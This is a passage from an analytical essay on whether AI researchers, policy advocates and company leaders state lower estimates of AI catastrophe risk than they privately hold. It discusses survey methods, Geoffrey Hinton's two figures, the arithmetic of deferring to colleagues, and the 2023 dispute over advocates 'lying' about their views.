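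The promise that honest answers score best reduces social desirability bias. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, people who had to give away real money donated 44% of their earnings, while those asked only what they would donate said 77%. A third group, also asked hypothetically but given the promise, said 47%. In another experiment, 40% of students voted to fund a public good when the vote was real, and 81% said they would when it was hypothetical. The promise lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and a simple warning about social desirability bias worked just as well.

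Those participants had little to lose by being honest. A researcher who fears for her job won't risk it for a bonus of a few dollars, so a survey would still have to hide her name. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists applications to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasting, but not to AI risk. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this general kind and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them for science, policy or business.

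### List experiments

A list experiment encourages candor by concealing individual answers instead of paying people. The surveyor randomly splits people into two groups and gives one group four harmless statements, such as "I have taught an undergraduate course" and "I own a bicycle". The other group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think AI is more likely than not to cause human extinction". People report only how many statements are true of them, so the surveyor can't tell which ones they meant.

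If people agree with an average of 2.1 statements in the first group and 2.4 in the second, the sensitive statement accounts for the difference of 0.3, which implies that 30% of people agree with it. The surveyor could then ask a third group about the sensitive statement directly. If only 15% of them agreed, the difference would suggest that half of those who hold the view hide it when asked directly. Someone in the second group who reports five still reveals that they agree with the sensitive statement, and someone who reports zero reveals that they reject it, so the surveyor should choose the harmless statements so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them.

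This protection makes the results much less precise. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the standard error of the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. The 95% interval around an estimate of 30% runs from about 2% to 58%. If the same 200 people answered a direct question and 30% agreed, the interval would be about 24% to 36%.

The AI safety field may be too small for a list experiment. Even if all of the roughly 117 people Bensinger invited in 2021 had replied, a list experiment would have had a margin of error of about 36 percentage points. A ten-point margin would require almost 770 people in each group. The 2,778 people who took part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey would give a margin of about seven points if they were divided evenly between two lists. Of the three methods, only reciprocal scoring has been used prominently to estimate AI risk,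 and it is the least suited to finding out whether people are holding back.

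## Geoffrey Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has said that the estimate he gives in public is lower than the one his own reasoning supports. He said this in a question-and-answer session with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR posted the recording on YouTube on 27 June 2024. About 38 minutes in, he put the existential risk at more than 50% but said, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He added that about 10–20% was a plausible figure, taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

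Hinton's first figure is his independent impression, and the second is his all-things-considered estimate. Wikipedia's editors added these labels to his entry in their table of p(doom) values, the only one of the 39 entries that separates the two. He gave both figures seconds apart and about the same risk, so neither a difference in definition nor a change of mind explains the gap.

### A rise, a fall, or neither

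In March 2023 Hinton wouldn't give a number. A CBS interviewer asked him for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, and he laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent". According to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, he added only that it was not inconceivable.

News organisations now tend to repeat the lower of his two later figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives only 10–20%, as does The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, which adds a time limit of three decades. Coverage of his BBC Radio 4 interview on 26 December 2024 had already included that limit. The interviewer asked whether anything had changed since his previous estimate, and Hinton replied that not much had, and gave a figure of 10–20%. But Sajid Javid, a British politician also on the programme, remarked that the estimate had gone up. Okezone's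 *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024) and The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) also reported an increase.

JLW Newsletter (2026) gave the opposite account, that Hinton started at roughly 50% in 2023 and came down to 10–20%. Neither account fits well with the METR recording, where he held both views at once. Anyone tracking his estimates could mistake a switch between two kinds of estimate for a change of mind, in either direction.

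Some people who want to raise the alarm quote only the higher figure. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes "more than 50 percent" and leaves out Hinton's reason for not saying it, though it does tell readers that this was his personal estimate. *Sources for "You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are"* also lists only the higher figure, taken from a clip on X. These quotations and the newspapers' versions are all accurate, but a reader who saw only one kind would get a very different idea of how worried Hinton is from a reader who saw only the other.

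### What he told Congress and the press in 2026

On 9 September 2026, a presenter on the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton about another researcher's claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, and said nobody really knew how to estimate it sensibly.

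The presenter supplied the 10%, so the answer shows what Hinton would accept rather than what he would have volunteered. It also covers a shorter period than his usual range of 10–20% over 30 years. A 10% risk in each of three decades gives a total risk of about 27%, so the two figures are consistent only if most of the danger comes early.

A week later, Hinton and other specialists briefed members of Congress behind closed doors at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the session was a briefing rather than a hearing, so there were no minutes or sworn testimony, and the public knows only what participants told reporters. Hinton told the members that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to put safeguards in place. Neither HuffPost Greece nor NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To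 Act* (2026) reports a probability from him, so we can't tell from the briefing whether he gives politicians a different figure, though the one-year deadline suggests he wasn't trying to sound moderate.

The size of the figure may not have mattered much to his audience. According to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026), John Kennedy of Louisiana, the only Republican who attended, said even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity as a superior species should be taken seriously.

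### Deference or shading

Hinton's 10–20% is shading if he chose it because of how people would react to a higher number, and deference if he chose it because he takes other people's opinions as evidence about the risk. His stated reason seems closer to deference, even though "I don't say that" sounds like he was holding something back. He said that others think the risk is lower, not that they would think less of him. When capable colleagues have seen the same evidence and are less worried, that is a reason to doubt one's own judgment. He also gave the higher figure in a recorded session, which suggests he wasn't trying to hide it.

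Yoshua Bengio, one of those colleagues, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, gave reasons of both kinds in a May 2023 interview with the Associated Press. He said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but called Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" (Fortune, 2023). If Hinton accepts that description, he should lower his estimate regardless of his audience. Bengio also worried that just saying "We're doomed" wouldn't help, which is a reason to say something milder whatever one believes. People can find it hard to separate these motives in themselves. The blog post *My AI Opinions*, for example, describes an estimate about the spread of AI, not its dangers, as one that "won't make the smart experts shout at me too hard".

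Hinton faces fewer of the usual pressures because he left Google in 2023 to speak freely. But he sees himself as a spokesman. In a documentary quoted by Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he says he has a duty to use his reputation to the full for this cause. A spokesman has to keep his listeners, and even the lower figure draws attacks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the 10% figure that coming from a scientist "doesn't make it scientific", according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026).

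Hinton's more recent explanations don't mention other people's opinions. In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, he calls his 10–20% figure more a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* summarises an October 2026 interview in which he said he wasn't predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared the risk to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into.

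A number with that purpose doesn't have to follow the speaker's beliefs closely, which may be why Hinton's has stayed at 10–20% since June 2024. Since then he has said that AI was advancing much faster than he expected, and that many researchers now think superintelligence is only a few years away. An average of everybody's opinions would probably have changed, unless growing efforts to make AI safe had offset the bad news. The METR recording is good evidence that the figure began as deference to other people's opinions. By 2026 he seems to be repeating it as a message he sincerely believes, without recalculating the number.

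### How much deference 10–20% requires

Hinton described no formula, but a simple average is one way to check whether ordinary deference could take someone from 50% to his public range. If a person at 50% gives equal weight to their own estimate and to colleagues' estimate of 5%, the average is 27.5%. The 5% figure was the median answer to most of the extinction questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

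Another method averages the logarithms of the odds. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Averaging their logarithms is the same as taking the square root of their product:

√(1 × 1/19) ≈ 0.229

Odds of 0.229 correspond to a probability of 0.229 / 1.229, or about 18.7%, which is inside Hinton's range. The weight that the person would have to give their own view depends on the method:

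| Public figure | Own weight, averaging probabilities | Own weight, averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 15% | 22% | 41% |
| 20% | 33% | 53% |

None of these weights is absurd, since a researcher who treats two colleagues as equals would give their own view a weight of one third, and one who treats eight as equals would give it one ninth. Hinton's public figure can therefore be a sincere all-things-considered estimate. Whether he should defer that much depends on how many of his colleagues have studied the question as closely as he has.

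The two methods differ most when someone is very confident. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, appears on public lists at below 0.01%. If someone at 50% averages their estimate with one of 0.01%, the result is about 25% using probabilities and about 1% using log-odds. A single colleague's estimate of exactly zero would make the log-odds result 0%.

Log-odds averaging also magnifies mistakes about what other people believe. In the METR session, Hinton said that Eliezer Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of the danger, a figure that the website for Yudkowsky's book says is wrong. Averaging 50% with 95% in log-odds gives 81%, while averaging 50% with 99.999% gives 99.7%.

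One argument for averaging log-odds is that the result is the same whether people average before or after learning something new. Suppose new evidence doubles everyone's odds, moving the person at 50% to 66.7% and the colleague at 5% to 9.5%. Those new probabilities average 38.1%, but averaging the original probabilities to get 27.5% and then doubling the odds gives 43.1%. Averaging log-odds gives 31.5% in either order.

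Both methods can go wrong if people have different evidence. Suppose two researchers start at 10%, and each finds a separate warning sign that raises their estimate to 40%. Each sign multiplied the odds by six. If the signs are independent, someone who knew about both should multiply the odds by 36, from 1/9 to 4, which is a probability of 80%. Averaging the two estimates by either method gives only 40%, so the researchers would do better to ask each other what they know than to defer to each other's estimates.

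### Counting the same opinion more than once

One person's deference does little harm to public discussion, but when many people publish adjusted figures without saying so, the next person to defer will adjust towards numbers that already include other people's opinions.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each form their own estimate, then publish a figure that gives half the weight to that estimate and half to the average of the other two estimates. They repeat this once, using the published figures.

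| | Own reasoning | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 31.3% | 26.6% |
| Ben | 20% | 23.8% | 24.7% |
| Chloe | 5% | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 45 points | 11.3 points | 2.8 points |

The average stays at 25%, but the gap shrinks to a quarter of its previous size each round, even though nobody has learned a new fact about AI. A newspaper reader who saw only the last column would think three independent experts had reached almost the same answer, and would trust it far more than the first column justifies.

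The average can also shift if people publish one after another. Suppose Dev believes the risk is 5% and publishes first, while Ella and Farid each believe it is 40%. Ella gives equal weight to her own view and Dev's figure, and publishes 22.5%. Farid gives half the weight to his own view and a quarter to each published figure, and publishes 26.9%. The published figures average 18.1%, while the private ones average 28.3%. Dev's opinion makes up 62.5% of the published average instead of a third, because Ella used his figure and Farid used both his and Ella's. A pessimist who published first would have pushed the average up in the same way.

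Readers can't work out a researcher's own estimate from a single published figure that has been adjusted toward colleagues' views. If the colleagues are at 5% and the researcher publishes 15%, the researcher's own estimate could be 15% if they didn't defer at all, 25% if they weighted both views equally, or 50% if they gave their own view a weight of two ninths.

People in the AI safety community adjust their estimates, sometimes by a lot. An employee of 80,000 Hours, who estimated the risk this century at around 5%, said they partly deferred "at a discount" to people who know a lot about AI and give high estimates. Scott Alexander lowered his 33% after reading the results of the forecasting tournament. Liam Robins, the blogger who published 3.38% in 2025, first reached about 37.5% by multiplying the probabilities of 11 claims. He thought this was far too high and cut the odds by a factor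 of about 17 to allow for biases and for considerations outside his model. These individual accounts show that the practice exists, but not how much of the field's apparent agreement comes from it.

### Publishing both figures

The obvious remedy is for people to state both estimates, as one reader suggested after Bensinger's 2021 survey. Readers could then average the independent impressions without counting anyone's view twice. They could also see whether a narrow range of public estimates came from separate reasoning or from deference. A researcher with an alarming private view might find it easier to mention if they could add that they know their colleagues disagree.

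Hinton's case also shows the main practical difficulty with giving two figures, since he gave both and other people quoted them separately. Editors and campaigners can choose between the two, and few headlines have room for both.

Independent impressions are also not fully independent. Hinton has talked about AI with other researchers for decades, so his own view includes arguments he learned from them. If two people each give 60% after reading the same book, treating their estimates as independent partly counts the author's opinion twice. And if Hinton is right that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, asking for a second figure may only add false precision.

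Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would divide the estimate differently. On their book's website, they write that giving a single probability is defeatist, and that people should give several, each assuming a different response by society. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if most people with high estimates hold the second view but everyone assumes they hold the first, their figures could discourage the efforts that would prevent the disaster.

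In News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, Hinton places himself among the reasonable people between those who say 0% and those who say 99%. He says his 10–20% also means that humanity will probably be fine if it does the right thing. That conditional claim is compatible even with his higher figure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that governments and companies handle AI badly, and the risk of catastrophe is 80% if they do and 10% if they don't. The overall risk is then 52%, although good decisions would leave humanity with a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

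## Policy advocates and the dispute over saying less than one believes

Hinton's lower figure seems to have begun as deference to his colleagues. People who lobby governments about AI face a harsher suspicion, that they understate their fears so politicians will take them seriously. In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of doing this. Alfour is open about his own view. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked whether AI would ruin everything, he said the most likely answer was yes.

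### An accusation of lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) describe an argument they had heard from too many people. It holds that stopping progress toward AGI would be great but won't happen, so advocates should ask for something feasible. According to the argument, advocates who voice extreme beliefs will lose credibility on the feasible request, so they should be tactical about what they say while avoiding outright lies.

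Leahy and Alfour called this lying, because they think that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is a lie, whatever the motive. They also thought the tactic was self-defeating, because an advocate who speaks mildly to stay inside the Overton window helps keep the window where it is and makes blunter people look like a fringe. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They said many safety researchers loudly endorsed these policies but kept quiet about their belief that all progress toward AGI should stop. People then told Leahy and Alfour that most of the community disagreed with a stop.

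They wrote that "many people" in AI safety believe progress toward AGI would already have stopped in a saner world, and that if it doesn't stop, there is more than a 10% chance that everyone will die. Their evidence was private conversations with researchers, investors, business contacts and politicians. They didn't say how many people had told them this, and they quoted nobody saying one thing in private and another in public. Most of the people they confronted would "just fumble", they wrote, but people might fumble because they felt guilty, were surprised or found a complicated view hard to explain.

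Conjecture's founders singled out one researcher, Paul Christiano, and called his silence the loudest. This makes little sense as a complaint about p(doom), because Christiano had published his estimates months earlier, though he hadn't said that AI progress should stop. Eric Neyman, a colleague of his, pointed out in the comments that a truck had been circling London's Parliament Square with a video of Christiano giving a 50% chance of doom. The campaign group ControlAI, whose director also worked at Conjecture, had rented the truck and was showing the video at about the time the founders made their accusation.

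### What the accused said

Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, and that he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought Leahy and Alfour had misreported what people believe. He disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups they criticised, then gave his own estimates to show how a person could be very worried without wanting the policy they assumed:

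| Circumstances | Greenblatt's p(doom) |
|---|---|
| No condition | 35% |
| An executive order pauses the scaling of AI models in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulatory agency passes into law in 2024 | 5% |
| The world pauses all AI-related progress, including hardware, for at least ten years | 3% |

He called these numbers "not well considered". They also don't measure the effect of each policy alone, because a world that could agree on a ten-year pause would probably take other sensible measures too. But Leahy and Alfour's inference can fail, because someone with these estimates puts the overall risk far above 10% yet can sincerely campaign for regulation instead of a pause on scaling. Greenblatt thought such a pause might achieve little, since chips and algorithms would go on improving. A pause big enough to satisfy him would involve asking chipmakers such as Nvidia to mostly shut down.

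Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought people had been fairly open about the danger from AI, and agreed that they should be, but he didn't think a generic pause would be good policy. He compared it to climate change, where he believes it helped when scientists said publicly that the risk was real and hurt when activists pressed them to endorse shrinking the economy. In a separate comment he said that if he had a magic button that would stop all progress toward AGI for 50 years, he would press it. These positions are consistent because the hypothetical button is certain to stop progress, while a pause might not.

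Neyman objected to the charge of bad faith. He argued that discussion becomes almost impossible once someone treats another person's words as calculated moves instead of taking them at face value. He therefore thought an accuser needs very strong evidence, and that Leahy and Alfour had offered very little about Christiano. The same difficulty affects any study of shading, because a researcher who sincerely holds a moderate view can't prove it to someone who assumes that moderate views are a pose.

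Another commenter, Joe Collman, argued that the post met its own definition of lying. Leahy and Alfour had accused people of "lying for personal gain", by which they meant gaining influence, even influence intended to save humanity. Collman argued that most readers would take the phrase as an accusation of selfishness, so it would predictably lead them to believe something false. Alfour replied that he could have been clearer, but maintained that some actions favour the person who takes them, whatever their ultimate goals.

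Several of these critics accepted part of the complaint. Collman thought advocates who called their proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" were implying, without argument, that a pause wasn't worth discussing. He wanted them to state both their ideal policy and the one they were pushing for. Greenblatt agreed that it was "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to stay respectable and gain power.

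### Bioweapons instead of takeover

The most detailed support for the accusation came from Eli Tyre, who agreed with almost all of the post but not with the word "lying". A few months earlier, he had talked to people in or near AI policy for a grant evaluation. He concluded that many of them said things they believed but left out other beliefs that would hurt their credibility. They typically argued for regulation by saying that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Tyre thought they considered this a real danger, but that most were more worried about AI taking over and chose the weapons argument because it was easier to defend.

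Tyre had also heard of pressure on other people to hold back. Almost everyone he asked about newcomers to the field worried that they would "poison the well". For example, inexperienced activists might embarrass themselves while proposing a licensing scheme to congressional staff, who would then associate the idea with them when a respected think tank proposed something similar six months later. Tyre considered this a real effect and guessed that it made people in the field conform, since one person's wild remark could damage everybody. He had heard one second-hand story of someone in Washington who lost standing after admitting to serious fears of an AI takeover. But one person he spoke to wanted a new group to openly say different things from their own organisation.

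Tyre's description is credible, since he had asked the right people, but it is limited as evidence. He described himself as far from the action and did not report how many people he spoke to. His claim that they privately worried more about takeover was partly a guess, and he noted that some of them would deny it.

Tyre thought that failing to volunteer a belief wasn't a lie, but that giving a falsely reassuring answer to a direct question would be. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, offered a test case from a 2023 Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, replied, "I don't know", called the question really difficult, and listed precautions that would be useful whether AGI was near or far. Habryka believed that Matheny was more worried than his answer suggested.

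The other commenters disagreed about how to interpret the exchange. Arthur Conmy thought that Peters had ended by asking about timing and that Matheny was therefore expressing uncertainty about dates. Ben Pace replied that Peters had used the word "apocalyptic" and that the two witnesses before Matheny had responded to it, so Matheny's answer looked like avoidance, though not lying. Conmy then mostly agreed. But nobody in the discussion produced a private statement by Matheny to compare with his public one, and "I don't know" may have been his honest answer.

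### Four ways to say less

The most upvoted reply to Leahy and Alfour on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that they had stretched the word "lie" to cover too much. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, it argued, so long as they don't misrepresent their preference elsewhere. Combined with Tyre's account, this gives four kinds of behaviour, which affect p(doom) figures very differently. Imagine an adviser who believes the risk is 30% and would like AI progress to stop:

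| Behaviour | Example | Effect on published estimates |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Answers "5%" when asked | The recorded figure is too low |
| Misleading emphasis | Says the danger deserves attention "even if the chance is tiny" | Nobody records a figure, but listeners infer a low one |
| Omission | Discusses only bioweapons and never mentions takeover | A worried person is missing from the average |
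| Honest support for a second-best policy | Asks for safety reports, and answers "30%" when asked | None |

Strictly speaking, only a false statement is shading. Omission contributes to visibility bias instead, so an investigator could not detect it by comparing every published figure with its author's private belief.

Whether an omission deceives depends on what the listener can expect to hear. Daniel Filan, a commenter on LessWrong, pointed out that he takes an iron supplement once a week and doesn't mention it in brief conversations, so people falsely assume he takes none. Nobody would call this lying, but a government that consults a specialist on the dangers of AI has good reason to expect to hear about the danger that most worries the specialist.

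An accurate estimate can also mislead if repeated without its condition. An adviser who shared Greenblatt's estimates could tell a committee that the risk would be 5% if it passed a good law, and a reporter who left out the condition would give the adviser's estimate as 5% instead of 35%.

### A senator asks the room

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, hosted a closed-door forum on "doomsday scenarios". He set aside an hour for long-term risks and another for solutions (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), he began by asking all the participants for their p(doom). One of them called it "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied widely or that people declined to give one.

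Views of AI risk at the Senate AI Insight Forum were likely to vary widely even if everyone was candid. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Omaar (2023), writing for a technology think tank in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, rejected the idea that AI developers are playing God. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) also lists a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the guests, and The Hill lists senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

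Schumer said afterwards that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected, and the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* reports that he told reporters the panel had taken a calmer approach. Participants may have softened their estimates in front of senators and business rivals, or they may have been candid and Schumer had formed his expectations from headlines. The forum was private, so readers cannot compare what each participant said there with their published figures. Refusals to give an estimate are also hard to interpret, since some people fear the reaction and others think the number is meaningless.

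### Fifty meetings in Congress

Advocates who say less than they believe assume that candour has serious drawbacks. Most of the evidence on how serious they are comes from people who spoke candidly and reported that it went well.

In May and June 2023, Akash, who worked for the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. Akash and hath discuss the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He first consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff, and one fairly prominent person told him not to hold the meetings. He had worried that staff would dismiss talk of extinction as science fiction, but they were curious and lacked basic information, and some said they were already worried about out-of-control AI.

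Interest rarely turned into commitment. About 10% of offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or helping with someone else's. Akash counted about four staffers, three Democrats and a Republican, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help. Many of the others were glad somebody was working on it but did not plan to do so themselves.

These meetings only partly tested candour, because Akash mentioned extinction but listed loss of control among other dangers and rarely made it his main point. He later wished he had emphasised it more. He also found that the culture among AI safety people in Washington discouraged him and his peers from being direct, although he thought some of them would lose influence if they said everything they believed.

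Akash warned that congressional staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and wouldn't tell him if he had wasted their time. One reader of *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* said that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen. Better signs of interest were actions that took the staff some effort, such as sending him draft work or introducing him to colleagues. Two members of Congress met him as a result.

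### The case for courage

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks caution in stating one's concerns fails even as a tactic. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence could wipe out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

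Soares's other evidence was the reception of his forthcoming book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They sought comments from about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also reported less favourable results. Few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Soares and Yudkowsky's table of everyone they had approached "quickly devolved into chaos", so there is no overall success rate.

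Some members of Congress praised the book privately but wouldn't endorse it in public. Soares took the private praise as encouragement. It also suggests that in mid-2025 politicians still expected to suffer for agreeing openly, the kind of gap between private and public opinion that Kuran described.

Much of the argument in the comments was about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped draft it concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid, because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a young industry. He asked why people who really thought everyone was going to die would request annual reports. He admitted that the veto was consistent with both theories.

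The researcher Buck Shlegeris thought a stronger bill would have been less likely to pass, and couldn't see who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. He also attributed the change of mood in Washington almost entirely to better AI. Soares replied that staff had already been receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. He recalled saying at the time that his version of the bill would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, though he accepted that hindsight might have affected his memory. The two therefore disagreed mainly about whether candour was worth the lost votes.

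Soares also suspected that debates over probabilities within the AI safety community affect how its members talk to officials. They argue among themselves about whether the risk is 25% or above 90%. When an official asks one of them how bad things look, they answer as if they were still in that debate and convey only doubt, although they are sure that the situation is reckless. Shlegeris was sceptical that this happens much. Another commenter gave a different reason for not saying flatly that AI development should stop. At a risk of 25%, the commenter argued, a badly run campaign to stop AI would make many possible futures worse, so the blunt statement wouldn't be honest.

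Mild arguments can also damage an advocate's credibility. Soares objected to people who believe the danger is substantial but say it deserves attention "even if" the chance is very small. One reader reported that sceptics in Substack comment sections commonly think effective altruists rest their whole case on a tiny probability of a huge disaster, and regard this as a trick. A former organiser at PauseAI had expected less extreme concerns to attract people who would later come to worry about extinction. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI but had no response. The organiser now wants to lead every message with extinction.

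### A hundred and twelve British lawmakers

Alfour returned to the argument in February 2026 with results from Britain. By then he was behind ControlAI's plan to tell politicians directly about extinction risk. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls experts warning against raising extinction or superintelligence with politicians and recommending "current issues" instead. He writes that ControlAI briefed over 150 lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. He also credits the campaign with two debates that the House of Lords held in January 2026, one on extinction risk from AI and one on a possible moratorium on superintelligence.

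The "spectre" of Alfour's title is a habit he sees throughout AI safety of finding a respectable alternative to telling people about the risk of extinction. A researcher studies how models work, a policy expert joins a think tank that hardly ever mentions the danger, and a donor funds both. He thinks each choice is defensible but that together they form a pattern of avoidance.

A critic commenting on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* counted the signatures and found that only 35 came from the House of Commons, about 5% of its 650 members. The others came from the Lords and the devolved assemblies. The critic searched for what five of the MPs had said about AI and found that one had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes, sexualised images and data centres. The critic also found that 33 MPs had signed another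 parliamentary motion about AI that same month, and concluded that getting about 35 signatures for a statement critical of AI isn't very hard.

That motion is the closest thing to a comparison group in the dispute, but the comparison is weak because its sponsors may have put more or less effort into gathering signatures than ControlAI did. Another reader asked how many signatures ControlAI had won per unit of effort. The group approaches politicians by cold email, so the answer depends on how many emails it sent. If it contacted 300 lawmakers, 112 supporters would be 37% of them, but if it contacted 3,000, they would be less than 4%. Politicians who find the subject ridiculous can ignore the email, so any harm from candour would show up mostly among people who never came to a briefing.

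Alfour answered that his aim was narrower. The experts had said politicians couldn't hear this message, and more than a hundred politicians had supported it. The evidence favours him on that point, since a single counterexample would refute the claim that no politician will listen. But, as the critic objected, it doesn't show that blunt briefings do more good than the work Alfour criticised. One reader suggested that politicians risk almost nothing by signing a statement, but would need real persuasion to support a law that stops companies from earning a lot of money.

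Habryka then made the original accusation against ControlAI itself. He guessed that the group's earlier campaign against deepfakes had been in bad faith, using a lesser harm to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading and defended its arguments about fraud and sexual abuse. Habryka knew no more about Alfour's motives than Alfour had known about those of the researchers he called liars in 2023.

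One of the more sympathetic readers gave a non-tactical reason for silence. Part of this person found the arguments for doom solid, while another part wondered whether the many people who think them crazy were right. The reader also disliked the government powers that a ban on advanced AI would need. Someone in this position speaks softly because of real doubt, but a colleague could easily think they were hiding their views.

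### The price of a high figure in 2026

In 2026 it became easier to raise extinction with politicians. Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February, and months later he arranged Hinton's briefing in Congress. These meetings are weak evidence about whether the size of a p(doom) matters, because Sanders has opposed powerful billionaires for decades and so had other reasons to listen to critics of AI companies.

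Outside Congress, campaigners still disagree about whether to lead with extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that people would join protests over jobs, surveillance and data centres, but not over extinction. John Sherman, who runs an AI-risk nonprofit, cares most about extinction but favours approaching it through other issues, or "side roads". The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement about everything would eventually drop extinction from its demands.

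McCoy and Sherman recommend the emphasis that Leahy and Alfour condemned, but they say so openly. If Sherman campaigns about data centres and tells anyone who asks that extinction is his main concern, he misleads nobody about his beliefs. His experience shows that an advocate's wording can hurt him more than his risk estimate does. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the wording.

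An experiment could directly measure how stating a high figure affects an adviser's access to congressional offices. An organisation that briefs congressional staff could have an adviser who believes the risk is 30% give the same briefing to the offices of all 535 voting members, stating that figure only to a randomly chosen half. It would then count how many offices in each half asked for a second meeting. If 20% did so in one half and 10% in the other, the gap would be more than three times its standard error, so the experiment could probably detect even a moderate penalty for candour. Nobody in the dispute has cited such a test, and both sides still base their arguments on dinners, friendly meetings and one vetoed bill.

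## Company leaders who warn about their own products

Some critics accuse the heads of AI companies, as well as policy advocates, of saying less than they believe about the danger. Others think these executives exaggerate it because fear is good for business. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have talked about catastrophe for long enough, and to enough different audiences, that readers can compare each man's statements.

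### Altman before and after the Senate

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He wrote that the machine might wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal. He gave no probability. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that he told a conference that June that AI would "probably most likely" end the world, but that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime.

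Sam Altman was still blunt in January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He told the journalist Connie Loizos that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", though he was more worried in the short term about accidental misuse.

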